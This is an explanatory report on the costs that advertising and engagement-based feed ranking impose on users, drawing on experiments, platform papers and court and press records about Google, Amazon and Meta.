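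Goldstein and colleagues note that an annoying ad could cost users more than it earns the publisher, since such ads often sell for less than good ones. Their figure is $1.53 per thousand views of a page with two annoying ads, or about 77 cents per ad. A publisher that sold both spaces at 50 cents per thousand views would earn $1, which is less than that cost. At $1 per space, it would earn $2, leaving 47 cents after subtracting the cost to users. But two good ads at 50 cents each would still be better overall, since they would earn $1 and cost users 38 cents, leaving 62 cents.

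These numbers are rough. The gain from replacing annoying ads with good ones was significant only at the 10% level, and the workers were sorting emails for a fraction of a cent each, which is quite different from reading the news. They could also switch to another job in seconds, and Goldstein and colleagues expect their results to apply best where people can leave that easily.

The cost they found is still small enough to be consistent with the Facebook result. If a Facebook user saw 1,000 ads a month, all as annoying as the worst ads in this experiment, the harm would come to 77 cents, about a quarter of the $3.18 loss that the Facebook study could reliably detect.

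### Switching ad blockers on and off

Someone who makes a bad purchase because of a Facebook ad may blame the shop and value Facebook as much as before. To find this kind of harm, researchers have to ask about the purchases.

*The Welfare Effects of Advertising Exposure*, a set of slides by Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti for a 2025 economics conference, describes a four-week experiment that put a price on ads for users. The experiment paid some Americans who used an ad blocker to remove it, and some who didn't use one to install it. An earlier draft, *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking* (2024), gives the detailed figures.

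Before the experiment, each person named the lowest payment they would accept for making the switch. A computer then drew a random offer, and only people who had asked for less than the offer could receive it, so overstating their minimum couldn't raise the payment and might lose it. The median minimum was $20 in both groups, but some people wanted more than $100 to see ads, and about as many wanted more than $100 to stop seeing them.

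Only people who had asked for less than $20.30 entered the experiment. Lin and colleagues told a random half of them to switch and the other half to carry on as before, and 370 people completed the experiment. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from one person to the next.

| Outcome | Removed a blocker | Installed a blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with browsing | −0.36 (weak evidence) | +0.16 (not significant) |
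| Satisfaction with purchases | −0.37 (weak evidence) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Regret about purchases | +0.24 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Amount spent online | −0.18 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |

People seem to have spent about as much with ads as without them, but they seem to have been less happy with what they bought. This kind of loss would not show up in click and sales records. People who installed an ad blocker also reported fewer negative feelings, such as loneliness or anxiety.

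The evidence is still limited. The draft tests about two dozen effects, so one or two could look significant by chance. People also knew whether they had a blocker, which may have affected their answers. Of those asked to install one, 29% dropped out before the end, compared with 8% of the comparison group, and several refused to install it at all. If those who disliked the blocker left, the benefits would look larger than they were. A blocker can also make pages load faster and stop some tracking, so the missing ads may not explain all of the effects.

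One finding changed between the two versions. In the draft, people who installed a blocker came to view online advertising less favorably. In the slides, their views hardly changed, but people who removed a blocker became somewhat more aware that ads can be useful. The results for purchases are in the same direction in both versions.

An earlier laboratory experiment did not find such an effect. Frik, Haviland and Acquisti (2019), in *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Consumer Behavior*, had 212 people shop with or without ads matched to their searches. Blocking the ads made no significant difference to the prices they paid, the time they spent searching or their satisfaction. However, the experiment lasted only a few hours, which left participants little time to regret a purchase. Its ads were also matched to searches, while participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment saw whatever ads appeared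 as they browsed the web.

A larger trial may settle some of this. In *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026) plan to compare 1,200 people over three months, with each person seeing no display ads, ads matched only to the page, or ads based on their own browsing. They will record how long people take to find and buy what they set out to buy, and will separately analyse purchases that began with a click on an ad. They had published no results when they registered the analysis in August 2026.

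### A small average effect can hide a large correction

Together, these experiments indicate that ads are unlikely to remove much of Facebook's value for the typical person who still uses it. They also suggest that annoying ads do measurable harm and that ads may lead some people to buy things they regret. None of the experiments changes the auction, so none tests a relevance term or a user-cost charge.

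The average effect of all ads on users could be zero even if removing the harmful ones would help users a great deal. Suppose someone sees ten ads, five that are each worth 10 cents to them and five that each do them 10 cents of harm. Removing all ten would leave the person no better or worse off overall, but a relevance term that removed only the harmful five would make them 50 cents better off. Comparing users who see ads with a holdout group that sees none would not reveal that possible gain.

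A second treatment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues comes closest to testing relevance. For another group of Facebook users, their extension replaced many ads with ones that Facebook had picked for other people, keeping the number and position of ads the same. People clicked the ads much less, and over 19 weeks they spent 13% less time on Facebook than the comparison group, though the amount of money they wanted for giving it up did not change significantly. This suggests that relevance affects how people use the site. But the extension swapped the ads after Facebook's auction had chosen and priced them, so no advertiser paid more for a poor match or had any reason to make a better ad.

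Like Google's experiments, Facebook's holdout group provides little evidence of how advertisers would respond, since they could still reach the other 99.5% of users. A charge in every auction might change their bids, ads and product prices.

To set a charge, a publisher also needs a separate figure for each ad. In theory that figure is the revenue the publisher later loses because of the ad, but these experiments estimate what users lose, whether or not they leave. Goldstein and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a minimum price for annoying ads, so that the auction would account for users' losses. However, their experiment priced ten annoying ads as a group, and a large publisher would need a prediction for every ad it might show.

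A publisher could test the whole rule instead, by running auctions with and without it for separate groups of users and then offering both groups money to leave, but detecting a small effect would take a very large number of people. If the rule raised the median valuation by 32 cents a month, a tenth of what the Facebook study could reliably detect, the publisher would need about a hundred times as many answers as that study, or more than five million. At that study's response rate, over 120 million people would have to see the invitation. Asking users about the particular ads and posts they have just seen is far cheaper, although no money depends on their answers.

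## Ranking posts and videos: engagement against what users say they want

Ranking unpaid posts has the same problem as ranking ads by clicks. The publisher can immediately log what people do, but not whether they were glad they did it. No advertiser bids on these posts, so the publisher can't charge anyone for harm and can only change the ranking score. Some publishers now ask users about individual posts and try to use the answers in the ranking.

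### How a feed scores a post

Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes the process for short videos. A lightweight model cuts the pool to roughly 10 to 100 candidates, further models predict how the user will respond to each, and the system sorts the candidates by score. The score in most feeds is basically a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that X (formerly Twitter) released in January 2026 predicts 15 kinds of response, from likes, replies and reposts to blocks and reports. The formula that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a like half as heavily as a repost and a reply 27 times as heavily, according to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular user will respond in that way, so a post gains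 points if that user is likely to reply, not each time somebody replies.

X's 2026 list also includes dwell time, how long a user looks at a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had welcomed the apparent absence of dwell time from the 2023 formula, because people stare at trashy posts that they would never share.

Suppose a feed has to choose between showing a political argument and a guide to fixing a tap. The weights and predictions in this example are invented.

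| Predicted response | Weight | Quarrel | Repair guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 20% | 15% |
| Like | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Reply | 20 | 4% | 1% |
| Viewing time in minutes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | **1.60** | **0.95** |

The quarrel ranks first, and half of its score comes from the chance of a reply. The publisher then asks a sample of users whether they want to see more posts like the one on their screen, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The model predicts a 30% chance of a yes for the quarrel and 70% for the guide. If the publisher adds this prediction to the score with a weight of 2, the guide moves ahead, 2.35 to 2.20. With a weight of 1, the quarrel stays ahead, 1.90 to 1.65.

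The order changes when the weight on surveys reaches about 1.6, so a publisher can truthfully say it uses surveys in its ranking while giving them too little weight to change what anyone sees.

### Choosing on impulse, judging on reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how engagement can rise while people get less out of a feed. They assume a publisher that cares only about its users' happiness, not about profit. Such a publisher can still serve its users badly if it treats engagement as a sign of what they want, like a host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it for guests who wish they had stopped eating.

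In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective side decides. It gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability q that it is still interested. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. This gives:

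expected items per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they looked at after they'd had enough. The user's reflective side also decides whether to open the app, and the user doesn't open it if the expected value is negative.

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a more moreish feed has these effects:

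| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A publisher that tracks only the middle column sees steady success until the user suddenly leaves. It also can't tell this feed from a much better one. If nothing were moreish and the user's interest lasted for 14 items, the visit would be just as long but worth 28 to the user instead of 1.

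Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. If the publisher replaces one good repair video with a padded series, each item might be worth 1.5 instead of 3, while q rises to 0.9 because the user hasn't yet found the answer. The visit doubles from 5 items to 10, and its value halves from 10 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it must be either more moreish than the most valuable content, or both longer-lasting and less valuable per item.

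Maximising engagement provably gives users nearly the best possible result if no content is very moreish (hard to stop watching) and all of it has about the same value. Moreish content can be good for people up to a point, if it's also more enjoyable on reflection. A survey after each visit could help a publisher find that point. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

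In the table, users lose 90% of the value before the publisher loses any visits. An experiment that finds no fall in traffic could therefore miss a large fall in satisfaction. Traffic may be an even weaker warning than the model implies, because the model assumes that people correctly judge what a visit is worth and that past visits don't create a habit.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

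In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people want what an engagement-ranked feed shows them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The researchers excluded ads. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing the feed.

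The most recent tweets are the baseline because they depend on whom people chose to follow, not on predicted engagement. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the algorithm's tweets scored higher.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| The author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
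| The reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both +0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

For tweets as a whole, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which also made them a little happier (+0.12). The study found lower satisfaction only for political tweets, where the algorithm picked angrier posts that people said they wanted less. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed.

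The algorithm also influences the comparison feed, because people follow accounts it has shown them and authors learn to write what it rewards, so that feed doesn't show what Twitter would be like without the algorithm. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. On questions about the tweets themselves, such as how angry the author was, GPT-4 gave similar answers, so the differences between the feeds probably don't come only from readers' political bias.

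### A feed built from people's answers

As an alternative, Milli and colleagues took the 20 or so tweets each person had rated and picked the ten that person most wanted to see. They counted a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and broke ties at random.

The selection based on what users said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The new selection did not significantly change how people felt about either side after reading. A feed of what people say they want might be more pleasant and also more one-sided.

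Tie-breaking may offer a simple remedy. With only three possible answers, many tweets tie, and when Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the selection became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The pool was tiny, though, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of it for engagement. A real publisher could search millions of posts for polite ones from the other side. Nobody used this feed, so we don't know whether people would have come back to it more or less often.

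### What happens to traffic

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects public evidence on ranking by engagement and by other signals, following a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Engagement ranking clearly brings more traffic than a chronological feed. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than those with a ranked feed.

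In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ordinary feeds they were compared with already had quality terms in their ranking scores, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

The better test is to add or remove the quality terms and leave the rest of the ranking alone. Cunningham and colleagues report two such cases with figures:

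| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality terms for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

In both cases, a team that decided after a few weeks would have chosen the lower-quality feed. In a third case, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone in 2012 and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention (whether people keep using the service) later rose. Figures exist for the losses, but Cunningham and colleagues give none for the eventual gains, so we can't calculate how much a publisher earns by waiting.

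This is evidence that ranking with too little regard for quality can reduce a publisher's traffic, but it doesn't show whether the people who kept watching were more satisfied. Broad measures of satisfaction rarely change in such experiments. When Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to favour exchanges between people, the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being.

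People who have worked at large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies don't optimise for engagement alone, because a platform has to be enjoyable to last. The YouTube and Facebook results support that argument when a harm eventually drives people away.

### Predicting the answers of people who were never asked

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the practice as "far from pervasive" across the industry. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using these surveys improved retention, but companies have since published some.

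Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules for guessing interest from behaviour had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the videos they marked as good matches were not. A model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2%. Meta then boosted videos with high predicted interest and demoted those with low predicted interest. In tests on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says that retention improved too, but doesn't say by how much.

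An obvious objection to relying on surveys is that hardly anyone answers them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed mostly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Users click on fewer than 2% of those questions, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views. A platform with a billion views a day would collect at most 100,000 answers a day, which is enough to train a model but provides no direct information about most users.

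If a single model learned from clicks, viewing time and survey answers together, the answers would have almost no influence. Li and colleagues therefore give them a small network of their own. It looks at pairs of videos and learns to score the one with the more satisfied answer higher. The main model, which ranks the feed, keeps learning from behaviour but also has to favour the more satisfying video in each pair:

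total training error = error on behaviour + λ₁ × error of the survey network + λ₂ × error of the main model on the surveyed pairs

The two λs set how much the survey counts. In a seven-day test on two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent. A seven-day measure of retention rose by 0.04%. Gains in retention are usually tiny, and *DrEM* (2026), which tests a different improvement to the same kind of video ranking, reports one of about 0.02%.

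These systems may not predict every user's satisfaction equally well. Kuaishou's question appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it never reaches people who reject the video immediately. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who ignore them. Meta gives some answers more weight to correct for this, and *USM* (2024) describes another platform's correction, after which user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

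The predictions are also weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Meta's survey model takes the main model's engagement predictions as inputs. It can learn that it is a bad sign when a post is likely to get a reply but not a like, as with the political quarrel, but it will have difficulty distinguishing posts that people engage with in the same way but feel differently about.

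None of these tests showed a short-run loss. Engagement and satisfaction rose together, which suggests that the earlier rankings were worse at finding what people like. Companies are also more likely to launch and publish changes that improve every measure. The results therefore provide little evidence about what a company does when a change would make users happier but reduce watch time.

### When people ask for more than they enjoy

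People's answers may also describe who they would like to be. Someone might ask for more science and foreign news and then scroll past it. The impulse-and-reflection model excludes this problem by assuming that the reflective side's judgment is what the person really wants.

The wording of the question strongly affects the answers. Workshop participants had found that people answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" They also had trouble getting people to choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three degrees of praise in between. Kuaishou's question is less likely to get wishful answers because it is about a video the person is watching at that moment.

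*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent experiment with feeds that contain more of what seems good for people. The researchers used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants got either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, including one that promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and another that added news from reliable outlets.

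With the alternative feeds, people spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. So X's ranking was apparently not maximising the time people spent there, at least on computers (the extension didn't work on phones). The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

However, people's reports of their experience on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.04 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two of the five feeds: one that added news and one that added posts contradicting political stereotypes. A feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had no significant effect on reported experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and contrary opinions can be unpleasant to read, and that the added posts may have replaced ones people valued. The experiment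 shows that time spent, reported experience and benefits to society can change in different directions. It doesn't test what users would have asked for, because the researchers chose the feeds mainly to reduce polarisation.

Publishers could instead let people adjust the feed themselves, but most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users touch the controls, apart from following accounts. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that lets people say in their own words what they want to see. In a test lasting several months, the system made the feed more relevant. Adding buttons with suggested requests increased clicks on the controls by 3.3%, but the buttons alone did not significantly improve the feed.

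### Coming back out of habit

A publisher can also rank posts by how likely people are to return, without measuring satisfaction. Pinterest did something close to this in a two-month test in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports that ranking posts by the chance that a user would save them and come back to them raised clicks on revisited posts by about 1%. Going back to a saved post is at least a deliberate choice, while opening an app every morning may be only a habit.

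*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) compares survey questions by how well they predict who will return to the platform the next day. In 18 countries, Meta asked different groups of people one of three questions about a video: whether it was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it.

| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
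|---|---|
| Past behaviour and user characteristics | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% |
| The same, plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% |
| The same, plus "likely to return" | 83.0% |

Meta built the last question into its ranking. A video gets a bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, and a penalty if it's below 38%. In a 14-day test, visits per user rose by 0.03%. Users seem to have benefited too, since reports of bad content fell by 1.4% and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

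But people who open an app every day will truthfully say that they're likely to return, whatever they thought of the video. The prediction accounted for their past use, which removes some of this effect, but probably not all of it. Bakhshi and colleagues also point out that next-day returns and a two-week test can't establish long-run value to users.

In the table, users' answers about whether a video was worth their time did not improve predictions of whether they would return the next day, even though that question is the closest to what a user would care about. The answers may have been too aspirational or inaccurate to help, or people may return to things they don't think are worth their time. In either case, a publisher that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts traffic will choose the one about returning.

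## Internal documents and court records: what publishers did when the aims conflicted

Outsiders can see that Meta chose the survey question that best predicts return visits, but they must guess why. Internal emails, presentations and testimony can show what people at a publisher knew about harm to users or advertisers, which options they considered and what they chose.

These records are a biased sample, because each side in a lawsuit picks the few documents that help its case, and people who leak documents also choose which ones to release. For example, lawyers suing Google had little reason to dwell on its decision to halve the number of ads on its mobile pages. An email also records only what one person thought on one day, and the company may have acted differently.

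The records also differ in how thoroughly they have been tested. The evidence about Google includes findings a judge made after hearing both sides, although the case was about whether Google had broken antitrust law, not whether users were better off. The evidence about Amazon consists of allegations that have not yet gone to trial. The evidence about Meta comes from press reports on leaked documents, and nobody has been questioned about them under oath.

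### Raising the runner-up's score

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had unlawfully maintained two monopolies. According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, these were in general search services and in general search text ads, which look much like ordinary search results. Google is appealing.

The judge found that Google could raise text ad prices by adjusting its auction, and that it did so without considering its rivals' prices. One method was squashing, which brought the runner-up's score closer to the winner's. In the earlier example, advertiser F beats G by 0.20 to 0.10 and pays $1 a click. If the publisher raises G's score to 0.15, F still wins but pays $1.50. Users see the same ad in the same place, and the publisher earns 15 cents a view instead of 10.

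A relevance term also changes scores, and an advertiser that sees only its own bill could not tell which kind of change had raised its price. But a relevance term depends on how an ad affects users, and in this example nothing about either ad has changed.

Google also sometimes swapped the top two ads at random. An advertiser could make a swap less likely by outbidding the runner-up by a wider margin, which encouraged higher bids. When a swap happened, users saw the ad that Google's own scoring had ranked second at the top of the page. Google's third method was to charge advertisers more for larger formats, such as ads with additional links.

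At the trial, Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's ads business, testified that such changes had raised prices by about 5% for a typical advertiser and perhaps 10% on some searches, and that Google tended not to tell advertisers. In slides published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the plaintiffs also quote Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, agreeing that a monopolist could influence an auction's outcome by changing its algorithm. The judge found that Google did this, but Varian's answer shows only that it could, since the same is true of any auction.

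Google argued that advertisers paid more because the ads had improved. That can be a good defence, since a click that leads to more sales is worth more, but it doesn't apply to squashing. F's clicks bring in the same sales at $1.50 as at $1, so the extra 50 cents comes out of F's profit.

The judge also considered a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. The judge treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because a company facing real competition would expect to lose users. The study suggests that a correction based on lost revenue would have given Google little reason to protect quality. It doesn't show that Google went on to make its results worse, and the judge also found that Google had the best search engine in the industry.

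### The 2019 dispute over query growth

The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023) describes Google's firewall between its search and ads teams, which is meant to let engineers improve search without thinking about revenue. Trial exhibits show that this separation weakened during the 2019 "Code Yellow", when revenue fell short.

In February 2019, two Google executives declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, because search revenue was likely to miss its quarterly target. In an email published by the U.S. Department of Justice, they listed slow growth in queries, particularly on desktop computers, as the first of three causes. They thought Google's Chrome browser might have contributed. They added that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue, and asked the recipients, including the head of search, Ben Gomes, to keep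 the message among themselves.

In an email of 6 February 2019, later a trial exhibit, Gomes told colleagues that "we are getting too close to the money". He thought it was fine to aim for more queries and more users, but that his team had become more involved with ads than was good for the product and the company. He wanted more focus on keeping users for the long run, and mentioned the privacy challenge from DuckDuckGo, a small rival search engine.

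He also explained why the number of queries was a dangerous target. Search Engine Land quotes him as writing that Google could easily increase it for a while in ways that were bad for users, such as turning off spelling correction or ranking improvements. The bug at Bing had accidentally increased queries in a way that was bad for users.

Gomes, the head of search, testified that the harmful options he listed were "things we would never do". The exhibits don't contradict him, and they show that he listed the options to argue against the target.

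The pressure continued in May 2019, when Dischler wrote in an email, also released at the trial, that the ads team's short-term aim was to reverse a loss of revenue caused by falling queries. The team was "neutral to mechanism" as long as that happened. Google could have met the aim by making it easier to start a search in Chrome, which would have helped users, or by making people search twice for the same thing. Either would have counted toward the target, so users depended on the search team to refuse the second.

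### Amazon's "defects"

In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. The FTC alleges that Amazon's staff called irrelevant ads in search results "defects", and that the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of them because they brought in more money than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. One of the FTC's examples is an ad for buck urine, which hunters use as a scent, in the results of a search for water bottles.

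Amazon denies breaking the law. When the FTC sued, David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, wrote that the case was wrong on the facts and the law, and that the practices the FTC challenged had helped lower prices and widen choice for shoppers. In 2024, the court allowed most of the case to proceed, and it later set a trial for February 2027. No court has yet decided whether the allegation about defects is true.

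If it is true, Amazon estimated the long-run cost of bad ads and decided that the ads were worth it. Suppose a shop replaces a popular bottle in its search results with an unrelated ad. Over a thousand searches, the ad earns $40, but ten people who would each have bought a $20 bottle give up. At a 15% commission, the shop loses $30 in commission and comes out $10 ahead. The bottle's seller loses $200 in sales, and ten people go without a bottle they wanted. A user-cost charge based on the publisher's own losses would let this ad run, because the advertiser is already paying more than $30.

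The growth of Amazon's advertising also has a more innocent explanation. Proserpio and Wilbur, writing on the Platform Papers blog, argue that nearly every successful platform ends up selling ads, because as a shop adds products, people find it harder to pick one out and sellers become willing to pay for a prominent position. They note that Bezos said in 2009 that advertising was the price of an unremarkable product, and said ten years later that he had changed his mind. Amazon's advertising revenue had reached $56 billion by 2024.

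That explains why a shop with millions of products would sell relevant ads, which can help people choose, but not why it would knowingly accept irrelevant ones. Proserpio and Wilbur also warn that advertising can turn into a prisoners' dilemma, in which each seller has to pay because the others do and the platform collects the money.

The FTC also alleges that Amazon penalises sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. If so, shoppers tired of the ads would have less reason to switch, because they would find the same products at the same prices on other sites, often with slower delivery.

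### Meta's revenue from suspected fraud

In November 2025, Reuters published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, by Jeff Horwitz. According to the documents, Meta estimated in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads that showed clear signs of fraud.

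Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He said the 10% estimate was rough and wrongly included many legitimate ads, but he did not give Reuters a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half over the previous 18 months.

Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. If the probability was lower but still high enough to raise suspicion, Meta charged them more to win an auction. Meta called this a "penalty bid" internally.

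Meta needs some threshold for banning advertisers, because the software makes mistakes and a wrongful ban can ruin an honest business. If banning and doing nothing were the only options, a threshold of 95% would make sense for a company that thought a wrongful ban was 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue. Whether that ratio is reasonable depends on whose losses the company counts. Meta loses revenue when it wrongly bans an advertiser, but most of the damage from a fraudulent advertiser falls on the people it defrauds.

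Other documents suggest that revenue did affect how far Meta would go in acting against questionable advertisers. In the first half of 2025, according to Reuters, the team responsible for them could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a planning document and was not a hard limit. Reuters also reported that Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion and earned about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the greatest legal risk. If those estimates were right, fines alone would not have made the ads unprofitable.

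In December 2025, Reuters reported that, by Meta's own estimate, 19% of its revenue from advertisers in China came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team brought this down to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to 16%. Meta said it had always intended the team to be temporary. Even so, the figures indicate that Meta could have removed far more of these ads than it did.

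### When a penalty deters and when it pays

Like the user-cost charge, a penalty bid makes a harmful ad more expensive instead of forbidding it. Whether it protects anyone depends on the size of the penalty and on how much a click is worth to the fraudster.

Suppose that the deceptive ad E, which one viewer in five clicks, belongs to a fraudster who makes $3 from each click and bids that amount. Its main rivals are still B, with a score of 0.12, and A, with 0.10. Meta has not published its formula, but one simple kind of penalty would multiply E's score by a number below 1:

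| E's score multiplied by | Winner | Price per click | Publisher's revenue per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | E | $0.60 | $0.12 |
| 0.5 | E | $1.20 | $0.24 |
| 0.25 | E | $2.40 | $0.48 |
| 0.1 | B | $5.00 | $0.10 |

A moderate penalty doubles or quadruples the publisher's revenue, but just as many people see the fraudulent ad. Once the penalty is large enough to remove E, revenue falls to 10 cents a view, the same as after a ban. The publisher therefore earns the most from a penalty slightly too small to remove E.

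Real penalties can do better than this, because fraudsters differ. Those who make only $1 a click would drop out at the first penalty in the table. Others have limited budgets. A fraudster with $1,000 a day to spend gets about 1,670 clicks at 60 cents but only about 420 at $2.40, so the higher price protects three quarters of the people who would have clicked. Stone told Reuters that the penalty was meant to make suspects less competitive, and that in tests it reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's total revenue. This suggests that some fraudsters did leave or buy fewer ads, but it doesn't show how much Meta earned from those who stayed.

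The theory of user costs also implies how large the penalty should be. An ordinary annoying ad may be worth showing if its value to the advertiser exceeds the harm it does. A fraudster's $3 comes out of the victims' pockets, so the ad can never be worth more than its harm. A charge equal to that harm would take at least everything the fraudster makes, and no fraudster who understood the terms would pay it. If known fraudsters still buy ads at the penalty price, that price is below the harm they cause.

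Some of the advertisers that Meta's software flags as likely frauds are honest, though. Among those it rates 80% likely to be frauds, one in five would pay the penalty despite being honest. A publisher could instead hold these ads back until the advertiser had proved its identity. An honest company would have to spend some time on paperwork, but the check would stop many fraudsters regardless of what their clicks were worth.

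### What competition changes

Google's 2020 study, Bezos's alleged order and Meta's estimate of its fines all involve comparing the revenue a publisher gets from a harm with what the harm costs it. Competition can increase that cost, because the publisher loses future clicks when users leave for an alternative.

Kempe and Lucier (2013), in *User Satisfaction in Competitive Sponsored Search*, model how strong this effect is. Search engines choose which pages to show, and users tend to pick the engine that is more likely to satisfy them. A satisfied visitor is worth 1 to the engine and a dissatisfied one is worth β, a number from 0 to 1. If advertisers pay for each view, β is 1, because the engine earns the same either way. If the chance of satisfying a user is q, then:

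expected revenue per user = chance that the user picks this engine × (β + (1 − β) × q)

Better results can therefore attract more users to a search engine, and may also make each visit worth more to it. If users have no alternative engine, only the second benefit remains.

The size of the first effect depends on how people switch. In one of Kempe and Lucier's versions, a user stays with an engine until a search fails, and may then move to another. Suppose that there are two engines, that the rival satisfies 60% of searches, and that β is 0.9. The table shows what an engine gains by raising its own rate from 60% to 70%:

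| Users' situation | Share of searches before | Share after | Gain in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other engine | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Users leave either engine after any failed search | 50% | 57% | 15% |
| Users leave this engine after one failed search in ten, and the rival after every one | 91% | 93% | 3.4% |

The last row could represent an engine that comes preinstalled on people's phones. Its users can leave, but most don't bother, so it gains less than a quarter as much from the improvement as an engine competing on equal terms.

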